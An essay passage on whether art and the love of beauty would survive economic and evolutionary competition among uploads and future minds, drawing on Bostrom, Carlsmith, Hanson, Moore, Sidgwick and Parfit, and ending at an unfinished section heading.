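The Aché lost dances because each generation had to learn them from the one before. Uploads would be much less likely to lose dances this way, because any copy of an upload that knows a dance would know it too. A population of a million such copies could shrink to one and the dance would survive. Recordings would also help, as they already do for people.

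Copying would also slow the decay of unused capacities. Suppose that a love of music neither helps nor harms the people who have it, and that one birth in 100,000 brings a new mutation that destroys it. Half the population would still have it after about 69,000 generations, or 1.7 million years if a generation lasts 25 years. If it depended on so many genes that these mutations were 100 times as common, the same loss would take about 17,000 years. Uploads could check each copy against the original and correct nearly every error, so a harmless love of music might last indefinitely unless someone edited it.

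But chance could still decide which minds got copied. If 2% of people take no pleasure in music and a company picks one person at random to scan and copy a billion times, there is a 2% chance that none of the copies will enjoy it. With three founders, that chance falls to 8 in a million. The range of tastes and skills depends on the number of different originals, because a billion copies of one person preserve only that person's. Competition could reduce that number to one if the copies of a single founder turned out to be the best workers.

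Later generations could undo some of these losses if they had kept scans of other people. An upload that had never enjoyed music could run an old scan, watch that person enjoy a song, and ask an engineer for the same ability. Storing a scan might take few resources, but running it would use hardware that could otherwise run a worker, and uploads that had never cared for music might see no reason to run one.

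## Does competition eliminate whatever costs resources?

The Northern Aché probably lost dancing because too few people were left to pass it on. Selection can remove a practice even from a large, thriving population if the practice leaves people with slightly fewer resources for reproducing. But a small disadvantage doesn't always lead to extinction. It matters whether rivals can take what art lovers own, whether anyone pays for art, and whether art lovers can wait until the competition is over.

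### A cost of 1%

Suppose that in each cycle of reproduction, lineages without art multiply by *w*. Lineages with art spend a fraction *c* of their resources on it, so they multiply by *w*(1 − *c*). As with Alexander's rats, the ratio of lineages with art to those without shrinks by a constant factor, here 1 − *c* per cycle, whatever the value of *w*. If *c* is 1% and lineages with art start out as 99% of the population, the ratio after *t* cycles is 99 × 0.99^*t*. The two groups are equal after about 457 cycles, and lineages with art are down to 1% after about 914. Uploads that copied themselves every two days would reach that 1% in about five years.

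Art-keepers' share of the population can shrink in this way while their numbers grow. If *w* is 1.05, they multiply by about 1.04 each cycle. After 100 cycles there are 48 times as many of them as at the start, although their share has fallen from 99% to about 97%.

Growth like that can't last. Once the population stops growing and consists almost entirely of lineages without art, *w* is close to 1 and the number of art-keepers falls by 1% per cycle. Their number halves every 69 cycles, so a million art-keepers would fall to one after about 1,375. Without growth, even a 1% disadvantage eventually eliminates the art-keepers if nothing else changes.

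### Two senses of "outcompeted"

Bostrom distinguishes two meanings of "outcompeted." Eudaemonic agents, who do some things for their own sake, might gradually lose their resources to more efficient rivals and die out. Or they might survive indefinitely, perhaps without declining in number, while their share of the world's population and wealth kept shrinking. He thinks the second outcome would still be a disaster, because the rivals would consume space, sunlight and matter that eudaemonic agents could have put to better use.

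A falling share isn't always a loss, though. Bostrom allows that efficient agents with no inner life could be a benefit if they increased the total resources available to everyone else. Art-keepers who own 5% of an economy of 10,000 units have 500 units, five times what they would have if they owned all of an economy of 100. They lose out when rivals take resources in fixed supply, such as stars, that would otherwise have gone to art.

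Secure property rights would stop rivals from driving the art-keepers extinct. If nobody could take their property, the art-keepers could spend 1% of their income on art forever. They would miss out only on resources that had no owner at the start, and Bostrom notes that they might claim some of those before faster rivals did. But he doubts the protection would hold, because rivals who became immensely powerful could seize the art-keepers' property in a coup or influence governments to pass laws in their own favor.

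Art-keepers could also gradually lose their love of art without anyone robbing them. But art can survive competition if lineages without it keep taking it up. Suppose 0.1% of them do so each cycle in the original model, where art puts a lineage at a 1% disadvantage. Art-keepers then settle at 10% of the population instead of disappearing, because new recruits make up for their slower growth. So art might survive if people kept rediscovering it, even though each lineage that took it up declined.

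### What a market pays for

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which selection removed a quality that earned no money. Twenty AI agents solved arithmetic problems for money. They all ran on the same language model and differed only in their standing instructions. Each agent earned 100 units per answer, right or wrong, and paid 1 unit for every token (a word or part of a word) it wrote. Whenever an agent went bankrupt, the experimenters replaced it with a new one that had an altered copy of the instructions of one of the five most profitable agents.

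Over 25 rounds, average use fell from 309 to 160 tokens per problem, and the share of correct answers fell from 37% to 10%. Agents needed more tokens to work out correct answers, so the careful ones tended to go bankrupt, even though there was no penalty for correct answers themselves. In eight of the ten runs, every agent left at the end descended from a single founder.

When Pilgrim and colleagues made tokens free and fined agents 500 units for each wrong answer, accuracy rose to 94%. When they removed payments and replaced agents at random, accuracy rose from 38% to 67%, although that rise could have been chance. Rewriting the instructions didn't by itself make the agents less accurate, so the collapse in the first market came from selection.

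The pressure was much harsher than a 1% cost. An agent that used 309 tokens lost 209 units on every problem, so its starting balance of 1,000 lasted about five rounds. The experiment also covers only one trait and one model. Still, it illustrates how much the outcome depends on what a market rewards, since accuracy disappeared from one market but flourished in the other.

Art might likewise flourish wherever somebody paid for it. Suppose a lineage of performers earns an extra 3% when it has no competitors, and this extra income falls steadily to zero as everyone else takes up performing. If performing costs 1%, performers settle at two-thirds of the population, where the extra income just covers the cost. Plankton coexist in the same way in Millidge's example, because each type does better when it is rare.

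But the performers depend on customers for their income. That income is secure only if listening helps the customers compete, or if some of them are rich and sheltered enough not to need to compete.

### Art after the race

The agents in these markets couldn't plan ahead, because nobody told them how the market worked. A mind that understood its situation could do without art for now, compete as hard as anyone, and make art once it was safe to do so. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, uses the term "strategy-stealing" for the idea that agents can copy the most competitive strategy whatever their values, then use what they win for their own ends. The term comes from game theory, where mathematicians prove that the second player in some games has no winning strategy by showing that the first player could use any such strategy too.

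If strategy-stealing works, competition is unlikely to eliminate art. A lineage that loved art could mine, build and bargain exactly as a lineage that wanted only paper clips would, and differ only in how it finally used the resources it gained. If art lovers started with 99% of the resources, they would finish with about 99%.

During the race, the art lovers would need extra resources only to remember what the race was for. Suppose that storing the plan to make art later slows a lineage by one part in a trillion. The art lovers' share would then take about 4.6 trillion cycles, instead of 457, to fall from 99% to half. In a race across ten billion light-years, they would finish a hundredth of a light-year behind.

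The competition also has to end, and Assadi, who traces the argument to a 2012 essay by Carl Shulman, describes how it might. In tens of billions of years, the expansion of the universe will carry groups of galaxies out of one another's reach, and rivals elsewhere could then no longer threaten art lovers who held one of these groups. Something similar may have happened on Earth, where hunter-gatherers on remote islands such as the Andamans kept their way of life because farmers had no ships that could reach them.

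Until then, the art lovers would live much as if they had no interest in art. Bostrom notes that groups that expect to lose a competition may cut back on enjoyable activities long before their rivals arrive, so the effects of selection appear almost at once. Strategy-stealing could mean going without music for as long as the race lasted, even if that was a billion years or forever. Assadi is unsure whether people would give up so much now for such distant benefits.

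A lineage can put off composing symphonies, but if it quarries a mountain range for metal, it can't admire the mountains afterward. Strategy-stealing therefore protects art better than natural beauty, at least for people who want the original landscape and would not accept a replica.

### Rivals who can't be bargained with

In 2025 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith examined where strategy-stealing fails. He first separated two problems that he thinks Alexander conflates in his essay on Moloch. In one, a race leaves everyone worse off, and everyone would like to stop it. In the other, some agents' values put them at a disadvantage, and their rivals don't want to stop.

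Two art-loving civilizations racing to settle the same galaxies might each burn 90 of every 100 stars they capture to reach the next galaxy sooner. Both would end up with a tenth of the stars they could have used for art, and neither would get ahead. Both would gain from a treaty to burn none, but they would need a way to make sure each side kept it.

One of them could instead be what Carlsmith calls a "locust," an agent that wants only to expand and consume resources as fast as possible. The art lovers can then burn 90 stars to keep up, leaving ten for art, or keep all 100 and lose the next galaxy. A treaty doesn't help, because the locust has no other use for the stars. Copying the locust doesn't help much either, because that means using up the stars the art lovers want to keep.

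How much the locusts would win depends partly on military technology. If whoever reached a galaxy first could defend it with few resources, the art lovers would lose only the galaxies that the locusts reached before them. If attackers had the advantage, the art lovers might have to keep arming themselves forever.

Carlsmith concedes that he picked the locust because it is the hardest case. Strategy-stealing is perfectly safe only if it works against every possible rival, so it is unsurprising that he can invent one that defeats it. This doesn't show that anything like a locust would ever exist, though there would be some pressure in that direction, because an agent that enjoys growth for its own sake never stops growing to use what it has. A ban on creating such agents might also be enough, if everyone else could agree on it and enforce it.

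Less exotic rivals could have an advantage too. Carlsmith mentions agents that are willing to lie and steal, have no frail humans to protect, or don't stop to consider whether they are making a mistake. An art lover who refused to demolish a cathedral for its stone would have less stone than a rival who demolished it. But the rival might have scruples of its own, and it is hard to tell in general who would have more.

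An agent can also save resources by not caring what its successors value. Suppose art lovers put off making art but spend 0.5% of their resources each cycle making sure their descendants will still want to make it. Their share would fall from 99% to 50% in about 917 cycles, only about twice as long as if they had spent 1% on making art.

### Can values and competition come apart?

If strategy-stealing worked well enough, an agent's success would no longer depend on its values. Competition would still reward skill and good planning, but it would stop favoring agents that didn't care about art. Writers on the long-term future disagree about whether this will ever happen.

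Digital minds could preserve their values much better than people do. Assadi points out that human values change partly because people die and their successors disagree with them. Artificial systems that did most of the world's work need not age, and they could return to an earlier version of themselves if their goals changed. Bostrom suggests "safety pacts" for minds that want to alter themselves. Before installing a new ability, an upload could give a trusted friend, or a copy of itself, the power to undo the change if the original upload would not have approved of the result.

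However, preserving values exactly may not be the best way to compete. If a new type of mind worked faster than any other but had tastes that were hard to predict, art lovers who insisted on testing it first would fall behind competitors who adopted it at once. Human societies are a loose parallel, because the most powerful ones today are not those that try hardest to keep their members' beliefs from changing.

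Art lovers might even do better by letting some of their descendants lose the love of art. Suppose one lineage uses 0.5% of its resources each cycle to copy its values perfectly, while another uses none and sees 0.1% of its members lose their love of art each cycle. After 1,000 cycles, the first lineage has 0.7% of the art lovers it would have had if perfect copying took no resources, and the second has 37% of that number. But the second lineage's other descendants, who no longer care about art, now compete for the same resources, and the losses continue for as long as the competition does.

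Assadi observes that competition can change what agents value, so if they later get a chance to stop competing and choose their future, they may choose differently than they would have at the start. This weakens the case for waiting, because lineages that set out to win the galaxy for the sake of music could win it and no longer want any music.

The outcome may depend on when invention ends. As long as minds keep adopting unfamiliar designs, they will struggle to be sure that their successors share their values. Once technology matured, they could check a design thoroughly and then copy it without further risk. But Assadi warns that stable technology would also give selection more time to work. Strategy-stealing seems most likely to save art if most lineages still love it when new designs stop appearing, and if checking a copy then takes almost no resources.

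### Paying art-keepers to compete

Bostrom considers whether descendants could protect eudaemonic agents by preventing efficient rivals from appearing. Careful copying could eliminate random mutations, but minds would still change unexpectedly as they learned, added new abilities or combined modules from different sources. A society could prevent this only by banning most experiments, and he finds such a "fossilized world" undesirable in itself. Besides, some people alive today would happily give up their leisure and make as many copies of themselves as possible.

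He prefers to change what competition rewards. Banning the outsourcing of mental functions would make many tasks less efficient. A government could instead tax outsourcing and subsidize eudaemonic minds, which do things for their own sake. Outsourcing would then continue where it was most useful, and eudaemonic minds could still compete.

Such a tax could be small. If art-keepers own a tenth of a society's resources and spend 1% of them on art each cycle, a 0.1% tax on everyone else would hold the art-keepers' share steady. The others own nine times as much, so the art-keepers receive 0.9% of their own resources from the tax. Both groups end up 0.1% worse off than if nobody made art.

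Bostrom doubts that the art-keepers' own spending would be enough to preserve art, even if they valued it highly. This is partly because of the robbery and changing values already described, and partly because the survival of art in the far future is a public good. Everyone who wants it benefits, whether or not they helped to pay. Suppose a million people could each give 1 unit to a conservation fund and, if they all did, the result would be worth 2 units to each of them. If the benefit rises in step with the donations, one person's contribution brings that person a benefit of only 0.000002 units. Each person therefore has a selfish reason not to give, and the fund stays empty.

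The harder problem is that other societies might not have the tax. A society that paid it would grow 0.1% more slowly per cycle than one without art, and its share of their combined population would fall from 99% to 50% in about 4,600 cycles. This is why Bostrom thinks that only a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making power at the highest level, could control evolution. It could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine or even a moral code that everyone followed and enforced. A singleton would have no outside competitors, so it could survive while being less productive than possible.

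He thinks a singleton could also govern settlements in distant galaxies, if it gave every colonizing machine a basic desire to obey its laws and to build only successors with the same desire. This would require values to be copied reliably, and whether they can be is in dispute. He acknowledges that a singleton would also be dangerous, because an oppressive regime could become global and permanent.

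A singleton could also form through war. Bostrom imagines a general war for resources in which each side includes both art lovers and their more efficient rivals. If advanced minds could permanently commit to an alliance, art lovers might join in return for a guarantee of safety, and some would be on the winning side. Less efficient agents could therefore survive even a war, although war would be a wasteful and risky way to reach the same result.

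### Three ways to choose the future

Assadi identifies two conditions besides a world government that could prevent an evolutionary future. Groups might coordinate strongly without a central authority, or defense might become so much easier than attack that each group could ignore its competitors.

His example of coordination is the Turkish fishing community of Alanya. In the 1970s the fishers there limited the number of licenses, divided the sea into numbered spots, drew lots for them and moved over by one spot each day. Nobody from outside had to enforce the system. Descendants who wanted to keep time free for art might similarly agree to limit how much they all worked. But the fishers all wanted there to be fish the next year, while a locust would want to use up the shared resource.

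If future minds shared their source code, as Chakrabarti suggests, they might reach agreements more easily. Assadi is wary of relying on this, since technology could also make deception more effective. In a 2015 contest, programmers tried to write software for inspecting nuclear weapons that looked harmless but secretly gave false results. The winning program let an object with very little nuclear material pass as a warhead, so that a country could get credit for dismantling weapons it had kept.

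If an evolutionary future is unavoidable unless at least one of the three conditions holds, it is at least as likely as all three failing. To get this minimum, Assadi multiplies the chance that there is no world government by the chance that coordination fails without one, and then by the chance that defense has no great advantage if both have failed. He gives no numbers of his own. Chances of 60%, 70% and 50% would give a minimum of 21%, while chances of 20% each would give less than 1%.

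This figure is only a minimum, because a world government could exist but fail to control competition, or could collapse after a million years. It also isn't an estimate of the chance that art will disappear, since competition could produce a world that almost nobody would have chosen but that still has a good deal of music.

Assadi is wary of trying to bring any of this about. He quotes the economist Bryan Caplan, who fears that a worldwide totalitarian state could last much longer than earlier ones, even if it stagnated, because it would have no freer or richer neighbors to compare badly with. Its rulers might subsidize art for as long as they held power, but they would choose which art. Agreements between independent groups seem less dangerous, though less likely to hold.

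The economist Robin Hanson objects to the whole project in *The Past and Future of Good and Evil*. He thinks that today's shared values are changing quickly and becoming less suited to survival, so they aren't precious enough to justify a world government that restrains competition to protect them. In his view, a civilization can preserve something unusual for long only by combining it with practices that help it compete, which he argues currently means letting capitalism run most things. He suggests, among other things, foundations that reinvest all their returns. An opera foundation that did this could grow very rich, but it wouldn't put on any operas while it was reinvesting everything.

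Art might do better as part of a way of life that was already spreading. A religious group with large families and a beautiful liturgy would spread its music as it grew. A breakaway group that kept the large families but gave up the music might grow slightly faster, unless the music was one of the reasons children stayed in the group.

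## Would a future without art, or with art unlike ours, be worse?

Whether losing art to competition would be bad depends on what makes art valuable. Someone might think beautiful things are worth having even if nobody sees them, or that no amount of ordinary comfort could make up for the loss of art. Others think art matters only because it improves lives, and they wouldn't regret its loss if descendants lived just as well without it.

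### Two worlds that nobody sees

The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick held that nothing is good except in relation to some conscious being. He argued in *The Methods of Ethics* that nobody would consider it rational to create natural beauty that no human could ever contemplate, even though people call landscapes good because they are beautiful. He thought that people who call beauty objective mean that one standard of beauty holds for all minds, not that beauty would exist without minds.

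G. E. Moore replied in *Hedonism*, a chapter of his *Principia Ethica* (1903), that he did consider it rational to produce beauty nobody would ever see. He asked readers to imagine the most beautiful world they could, with mountains, rivers, sunsets and stars in exquisite proportion, and then the ugliest, nothing but a heap of filth. Nobody has ever lived or could ever live in either world. Moore thought it would still be better for the beautiful world to exist, and that anyone who could produce one of them would have a reason to choose the beautiful one.

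Since Sidgwick's principle allows no exceptions, Moore needed only one case in which unseen beauty made a difference. He admitted that nobody was likely to face the choice, and that in practice people should put greater goods before beauty. But descendants spreading through space might face a similar choice, such as whether to break up a beautiful planet for its metal when nobody would ever visit it.

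The trouble with the example is that readers have to picture both worlds, so in a sense they look at them. Their preference for the beautiful world could come from imagining the view. Similarly, someone who pictures two meals that nobody will ever eat may feel that it would be better for the delicious one to exist, probably because they are imagining the taste.

Moore himself soon gave up most of the claim. In *The Ideal*, a later chapter of the same book, he called the value of unseen beauty "so small as to be negligible" compared with that of being conscious of beauty. In *Intrinsic Value*, a chapter of his *Ethics* (1912), he held that nothing could be good in itself unless it contained both feeling and some other form of consciousness, which leaves the unseen world with no value at all. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy* (2005), the claim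 about the two worlds was among the most contested in *Principia Ethica*, but some environmental ethicists now hold a similar view about nature.

Moore never doubted that *enjoying* beauty was valuable. In *Principia Ethica* he ranked it with personal affection as one of the two greatest goods. This enjoyment requires an awareness of an object's beautiful qualities and a fitting emotion toward them. A person who felt the right emotion for Beethoven's Fifth Symphony without hearing any of it would have nothing of much value, and neither would a person who heard every note but noticed no melody or harmony.

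He also thought that admiring something real is better than admiring something imaginary, and that the difference is greater than the value the real thing has on its own. He called a whole an organic unity if its value differs from the sum of the values of its parts. Suppose that admiring an imaginary lagoon is worth 3 units and a real lagoon that nobody sees is worth 0. Admiring the real lagoon might be worth 8, with the extra 5 coming from the combination. If a virtual lagoon counts as imaginary, Bostrom's uploads would get less value from admiring the one beside their desks than people get from admiring a real one, and even less if they mistook it for real.

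### Muzak and potatoes

Competition among minds that can copy themselves might produce many more lives while making each of them poorer. Derek Parfit, in *Overpopulation and the Quality of Life* (1986), asked whether such an exchange could be an improvement. He compared world A, where ten billion people have wonderful lives, with a far larger world Z, where everyone's life is barely worth living. Nobody in Z suffers, but "all they have is muzak and potatoes." (Muzak is the bland recorded music that shops and elevators play.)

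If each life in A contains 100 units of happiness and each life in Z contains 1, Z has more happiness in total once its population passes a trillion. Anyone who thinks that only the total matters must then prefer Z. Parfit called this the Repugnant Conclusion.

He didn't expect anyone to face this choice in practice, because it takes many resources just to make a person's life worth living. Uploads might come closer to facing it. If an upload could have a tolerable life on very little hardware, the crowded population that Bostrom describes might look something like Z.

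Someone who rejects the idea that only the total matters can still be led to the Repugnant Conclusion. Parfit describes a series of worlds, each seemingly better than the one before, that leads down to something like Z. In some steps, everyone becomes better off and many extra people with lives worth living are added. In others, the best-off people lose a little while an equally large group of worse-off people gains much more. Both kinds of change are hard to object to unless one thinks the best-off people matter most, a view Parfit considered monstrous.

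Parfit's tentative answer was a view he called perfectionism, which holds that a change that destroys one of the best things in life makes the world worse even if it brings people a large net benefit. These things include the best kinds of creative activity, aesthetic experience and personal relationships. Parfit imagines a series of losses to the best-off people, in which Mozart's music disappears first, then Haydn's, then Venice, then Verona. A perfectionist would reject the change that destroys Mozart's music. The people who lose it might hardly be worse off, since they could hear many extra performances of Haydn, but the world would no longer contain one of its best things.

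Parfit supports this with a choice about a single life. He could have a hundred years of the highest quality, which he calls the Century of Ecstasy, or live forever on muzak and potatoes, which he calls the Drab Eternity. If the century were worth a million units and each drab day were worth one, the eternity would be worth more after about 2,740 years. Parfit would still choose the century, because he thinks no number of drab days could be as good for him.

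### How much can outweigh Mozart?

Parfit wrote that perfectionism seemed to him, "at times, crazy." One of the serious problems he saw is that good things don't come in sharply separate grades. Haydn is nearly as good as Mozart, other composers are nearly as good as Haydn, and so on down to muzak. Suppose that a million hours of each grade of music are worth more than one hour of the grade just above it. If muzak is ten grades below Mozart, then 10^60 hours of muzak are worth more than one hour of Mozart. To avoid this conclusion, a perfectionist has to say that at some point no amount of slightly worse music can make up for losing the slightly better music, which is hard to believe.

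Perfectionism also needs some limit when people are suffering. Parfit rejects the view, which he associates with Nietzsche, that preserving the best things always matters more than preventing great suffering. He could set the problem aside because nobody suffers in the worlds he was comparing. Real competition might cause suffering, though, and few people would accept a famine to keep Mozart's music.

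Even if perfectionism is true, it explains only part of what seems wrong with Z. A composer in constant pain may write great music and still have a life barely worth living. Parfit also considers a version of Z in which everyone has one of the best experiences once and otherwise lives on muzak and potatoes. With two trillion people, that world would contain as many of these experiences as a world of ten billion people who had 200 each. Parfit finds this version less repugnant than the original but still finds it hard to believe that it would be better than A.

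Lecture notes from Pomona College raise the objection that perfectionism gives up one of utilitarianism's attractions, an account of value that is neither judgmental nor elitist. A utilitarian doesn't have to tell someone who prefers muzak that Mozart is better. The notes suggest that this loss may be worth accepting.

Others think perfectionism has nothing to explain. *The Repugnant Conclusion Isn't*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, attributes people's reluctance to prefer Z to a failure of imagination. Readers may well picture themselves in Z, bored and missing their favorite records, although Parfit specifies that these lives contain nothing bad. They may also be unable to grasp how many people Z contains. Parfit thought this was no obstacle, since anyone can imagine one drab life and then suppose there are very many.

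A more modest view avoids some of these problems. Moore thought in 1912 that many things are good in themselves and that we can't measure the value of the rest by any one of them. Someone who agrees can give the enjoyment of art great weight and still prefer Z if Z is large enough. But on this view, only a large gain elsewhere could justify losing art. That seems easier to defend than perfectionism, and it is enough to condemn a future that gave up art for slightly higher output.

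### Art as part of a good life

Sidgwick thought art is valuable only to the extent that it makes conscious beings happier. He observed that people tend to praise beautiful things roughly in proportion to the pleasure they give. He admitted that some cultivated people regard art as an end apart from this pleasure, but he thought they couldn't justify its importance on calm reflection without appealing to happiness.

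Sidgwick still thought it "indirectly" rational to pursue beauty for its own sake rather than merely as a means, because people are happier if they care about things other than happiness. A violinist absorbed in a sonata probably enjoys it more than one who keeps checking whether she is enjoying herself. Descendants who kept art but valued it only as a means, like Bostrom's workers who see a lovely view as an aid to getting the job done, might therefore be less happy, and so worse off even by Sidgwick's standard.

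Sidgwick also challenged his opponents to say how much happiness people should give up for a given amount of beauty. He had looked for a systematic answer and found none. Moore replied that philosophy shouldn't seek unity and system at the expense of truth. This is fair, but a society deciding how much to tax everyone else to support its artists would still need a rough answer to Sidgwick's question.

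Moore's best argument against Sidgwick compares a drunkard who takes intense pleasure in breaking crockery to a man who fully appreciates *King Lear*. If both feel the same amount of pleasure, Sidgwick's view implies that their states of mind are equally worth having. Moore found this almost impossible to believe, though he conceded he couldn't prove it false. He also argued that if two worlds contain equal pleasure, but only one also contains knowledge and a full appreciation of beauty, Sidgwick has no reason to prefer that one.

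Someone who thinks art has value only within people's lives can still think that a good life takes more than happiness. The philosopher Panos Paris defends an older view of beauty as a fundamental part of a flourishing life, in a journal issue that Drummond and Earley introduce in *Editors' Introduction*. He thinks beauty involves pleasure in an object's form, through which the object reveals some deeper value. If so, a pill that produced the same amount of pleasure could not replace it. But nobody needs every kind of beauty to flourish. People with musical anhedonia get no pleasure from music, and many of them presumably have good lives.

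### Four futures

These views differ on some of the futures that competition might produce. In the table, "the same happiness" means as much happiness as descendants would have had with art.

| Future | Unseen beauty has value (Moore in 1903) | The best things are irreplaceable (Parfit's perfectionism) | Art matters only through happiness (Sidgwick) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contented workers with no art | A small loss, since natural beauty could remain | A grave loss, however many workers there are | No loss, given the same happiness |
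| Displays that nobody enjoys | Some value, if the displays are beautiful | Little or nothing of the best remains | A waste of effort |
| Strange art that strange minds enjoy | Good, if the art is beautiful | Good, if it is among the best things | Good, because they enjoy it |
| An archive of human art with no audience | Some value, if the works themselves survive | A grave loss, perhaps a reversible one | Worthless unless someone enjoys it later |

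The sharpest disagreement is over the contented workers, who could be Bostrom's joyfully eager uploads. If they are also fond of one another, they have kept some of what Parfit counts among the best things. But anyone who agrees with Moore that the pleasure of watching *King Lear* is better than the drunkard's should think the workers are missing something important, even if they are perfectly happy. Sidgwick would need evidence that art would make them happier before he agreed.

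Displays that nobody enjoys are the least attractive of the four. Uploads might play difficult sonatas for a panel of possible employers who count the wrong notes and feel nothing. The panel might recognize every beautiful quality in the music and still lack the emotion that Moore thought appreciation required. If the players don't enjoy the music either, the contest may be worse than silence, because they could have spent the time on something they liked. A performer absorbed in solving a musical problem would be different, since Parfit includes creative activity among the best things.

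Art unlike ours might consist of slow changes in a magnetic field that humans can't sense, made by minds that find them deeply moving. Bostrom thinks it makes no fundamental moral difference whether a conscious mind runs on neurons or silicon. Sidgwick wrote as if only human lives mattered here, but he noted that most utilitarians also count the pleasures of animals. The same reasoning extends to the pleasures of machines that can feel.

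Moore's view is more demanding, because he thought that admiring something ugly, which he called an error of taste, was often positively bad. But humans would be poor judges of whether the magnetic art was ugly, because they couldn't sense the field. Moore points out that even a man who can see a beautiful picture may find nothing beautiful in it, because he fails to notice the qualities that make it so.

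The archive's value may depend on what it contains. A painting in an empty museum still has its colors and shapes, so it might have the value Moore once claimed for unseen mountains. But a symphony stored on a disk makes no sound, and the disk is no more beautiful than any other disk. Even Moore's early view would give little reason to preserve the symphony if nobody could ever play it.

If someone *might* play the archive, every view in the table gives a reason to keep it. An archive with a 1% chance of reaching a billion listeners has an expected audience of ten million. But in a society like the one Bostrom calls "uninhabited," which is full of intelligent machinery but has no conscious beings, nobody could be moved by the archive, so preserving art for that society would be pointless unless conscious minds might return.

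### The nightingale and the toad

Bostrom thinks music, humor and poetry plausibly make life better in themselves, apart from their social benefits. If descendants still make elaborate displays, it may be unclear whether art has survived. Those displays might be like "the nightingale's rapturous song" or more like the toad's "monosyllabic croak."

Bostrom's contrast between the nightingale and the toad seems to rely on how the two sound to people. Both animals call to attract mates, and a female toad presumably prefers the croak, so neither the purpose of the calls nor how well they work favors the nightingale. If there is a standard of beauty that holds for all minds, as realists about beauty think, the nightingale may be the better singer. Without such a standard, the listener's experience is what matters, and a future creature might get more from its own kind's croaking than any human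 gets from a nightingale.

Chakrabarti asks what would make a superintelligence an acceptable heir to humanity, or a "Good Successor," and whether it would make and enjoy art. Chakrabarti assumes that a universe of computers devoted only to industry, economic optimization and colonization would not be valuable, and proposes that beauty, natural or created, could make such a universe worth having.

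A superintelligence with no equals might have no one to communicate with, which would remove one of the main reasons people make art. But Chakrabarti suggests other reasons it might create. It might simulate the humans who built its ancestors, much as people visit museums. It might make beautiful things in the hope of improving life for less advanced societies. Or it might have something like a drive for pleasure, and create "just because." If it did simulate those humans, the archive of human art might still have an audience.

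Most of these suggestions assume a mind with resources to spare and some inclination to create. They are most plausible for a superintelligence that started out loving art and never had to compete, or one that kept its values until the competition ended.

Chakrabarti offers a useful test of whether such a mind is making art. The essay is mainly about things made because the maker enjoys making them, with relatively little connection to trade or solving practical problems. By that test, the magnetic patterns could be art, but the sonatas that uploads play joylessly for employers would not be. The test leaves out art that people make for money, though a painter working on commission may still care about the picture for its own sake.

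Resemblance to human art is a worse test, because art could lose that resemblance without ever disappearing. Chakrabarti discusses two societies from Iain M. Banks's science fiction: the Culture, which stays recognizably the same for thousands of years, and the Zetetic Elench, who keep changing themselves in response to the civilizations they meet. If the Elench made art, it might change so gradually that each generation found the next one's work only slightly odd, yet after enough generations no human would recognize it. Moore might ask whether the latest works were beautiful, while for Sidgwick it would be enough that somebody enjoyed them.

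People today might not be able to tell whether a very alien mind was making art at all. In Stanisław Lem's *Solaris*, which Chakrabarti also mentions, visiting scientists try to understand an intelligent ocean that covers a planet, and they always fail. If an ocean like that produced patterns on its surface, an observer couldn't easily tell whether it was making art, calculating or regulating its temperature.

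### Could interesting art run out?

Art could also decline because artists had already made nearly everything worth making. Bryan Caplan and Robin Hanson argued about this in 2010. Hanson had often told Caplan that people would discover all useful science and technology within a million years. In an Econlib post, Caplan asked whether Hanson would say the same about art. If there is only so much science to discover, perhaps there is only so much interesting art to create.

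Hanson replied on Overcoming Bias that descendants would keep finding new stories, art and theorems, because there are too many possible combinations to exhaust. But each new work would have close substitutes among billions of earlier ones. Creatures like us would get hardly any more value from the latest million works than their ancestors got from the million before.

A simple model shows how this could happen. Suppose the quality of each new story is a random number between 0 and 100. The best of 9 stories then scores 90 on average, the best of 99 scores 99, and the best of 999,999 scores 99.9999. Authors can keep writing forever and occasionally produce a new best story, but the improvement will be too small for any reader to notice.

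The model leaves out the pleasure of novelty, which Hanson also sets aside because he thinks it can't contribute much to economic growth. That may be reasonable for growth but not for art, since a good new story can be worth reading even if an equally good one already exists. In Schmidhuber's example, a drummer becomes boring once the listener has learned the pattern, however beautiful it is.

Hanson doubts that competition would produce minds that got ever more value from ever rarer works, though he concedes that someone might create them. He thinks people evolved to value rare and difficult combinations because finding them signaled useful abilities. Those abilities have limits, so the value of signaling them should too. Much of that value is also relative, because artists gain reputation at one another's expense. This argument depends on the signaling account of art. If people enjoy new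 patterns because they learn from them, as Schmidhuber thinks, a limit on artists' abilities wouldn't by itself limit the enjoyment.

Andy Wood, a commenter on Caplan's post, thought selection would narrow the range further. He argued that after millions of years, descendants would have explored enough possible art to find the works that helped them reproduce, and would ignore or forget the rest. Another reader replied that there would always be a market for artists and that creativity does help people reproduce, citing rock stars as an example.

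Listeners with ordinary lifespans would be in little danger of running out of new music. Hearing a billion three-minute songs once each, nonstop, would take about 5,700 years, and every child would start with all of them unheard. Composers would have more to regret, since they could add almost nothing to what already existed. Whether that matters depends again on whether creating beauty has value apart from contemplating it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Moore thought it did not, so he could be content with a future that replayed old masterpieces forever. Parfit lists creative activity among the best things in life, so for him a world with devoted listeners but no composers would still have lost something.

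## Does learning where the love of beauty came from undermine it?

Moore thought that enjoying *King Lear* was better than enjoying the sound of breaking crockery, and Parfit would have chosen a century of the best things in life over an eternity of muzak. Both relied on human taste. But if people love music because it once helped their ancestors find mates or hold a group together, perhaps this love is no evidence that music is worth having, and nobody needs to regret its disappearance.

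This is a debunking argument, an argument that a belief or attitude loses its standing because of how it arose. For beauty, it has three steps:

1. Evolution explains why people find certain things beautiful or moving.
2. Evolution favored those responses because they helped people reproduce, and not because they detected real beauty.
3. So the responses are no guide to what is really beautiful.

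This conclusion doesn't imply that our judgments of beauty are false. Suppose someone thinks, before seeing a landscape, that it has a 50% chance of being beautiful. If people are three times as likely to be moved by a beautiful landscape as by one that isn't, being moved should raise her estimate to 75%. If selection made people equally likely to be moved either way, her estimate should stay at 50% rather than fall to zero, because an unreliable response can still be correct, just as a thermometer stuck at 20 degrees is right when the temperature is 20 degrees.

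Even if the argument works, it would only leave people unsure whether their descendants had lost anything by giving up art. It wouldn't show that a future without art would be no worse.

### Street's dilemma

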